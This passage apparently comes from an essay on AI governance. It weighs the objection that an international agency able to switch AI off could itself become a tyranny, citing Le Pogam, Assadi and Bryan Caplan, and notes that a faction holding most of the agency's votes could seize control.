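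Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The objection applies even more strongly to a world body, because its victims couldn't flee to another country. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world state could last very long. Its leaders would never see a better way of life elsewhere, and they could let their economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising than world government, though states strong enough to resist a tyrannical agency could also resist its inspectors.

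Shared control of the agency would be very different from rule by one company or one president, but a single body would still be at the top. Its members would have to keep control shared for as long as the danger lasted. A faction that gathered eight of the ten votes would hold the power everyone had feared the winner of a race would take.
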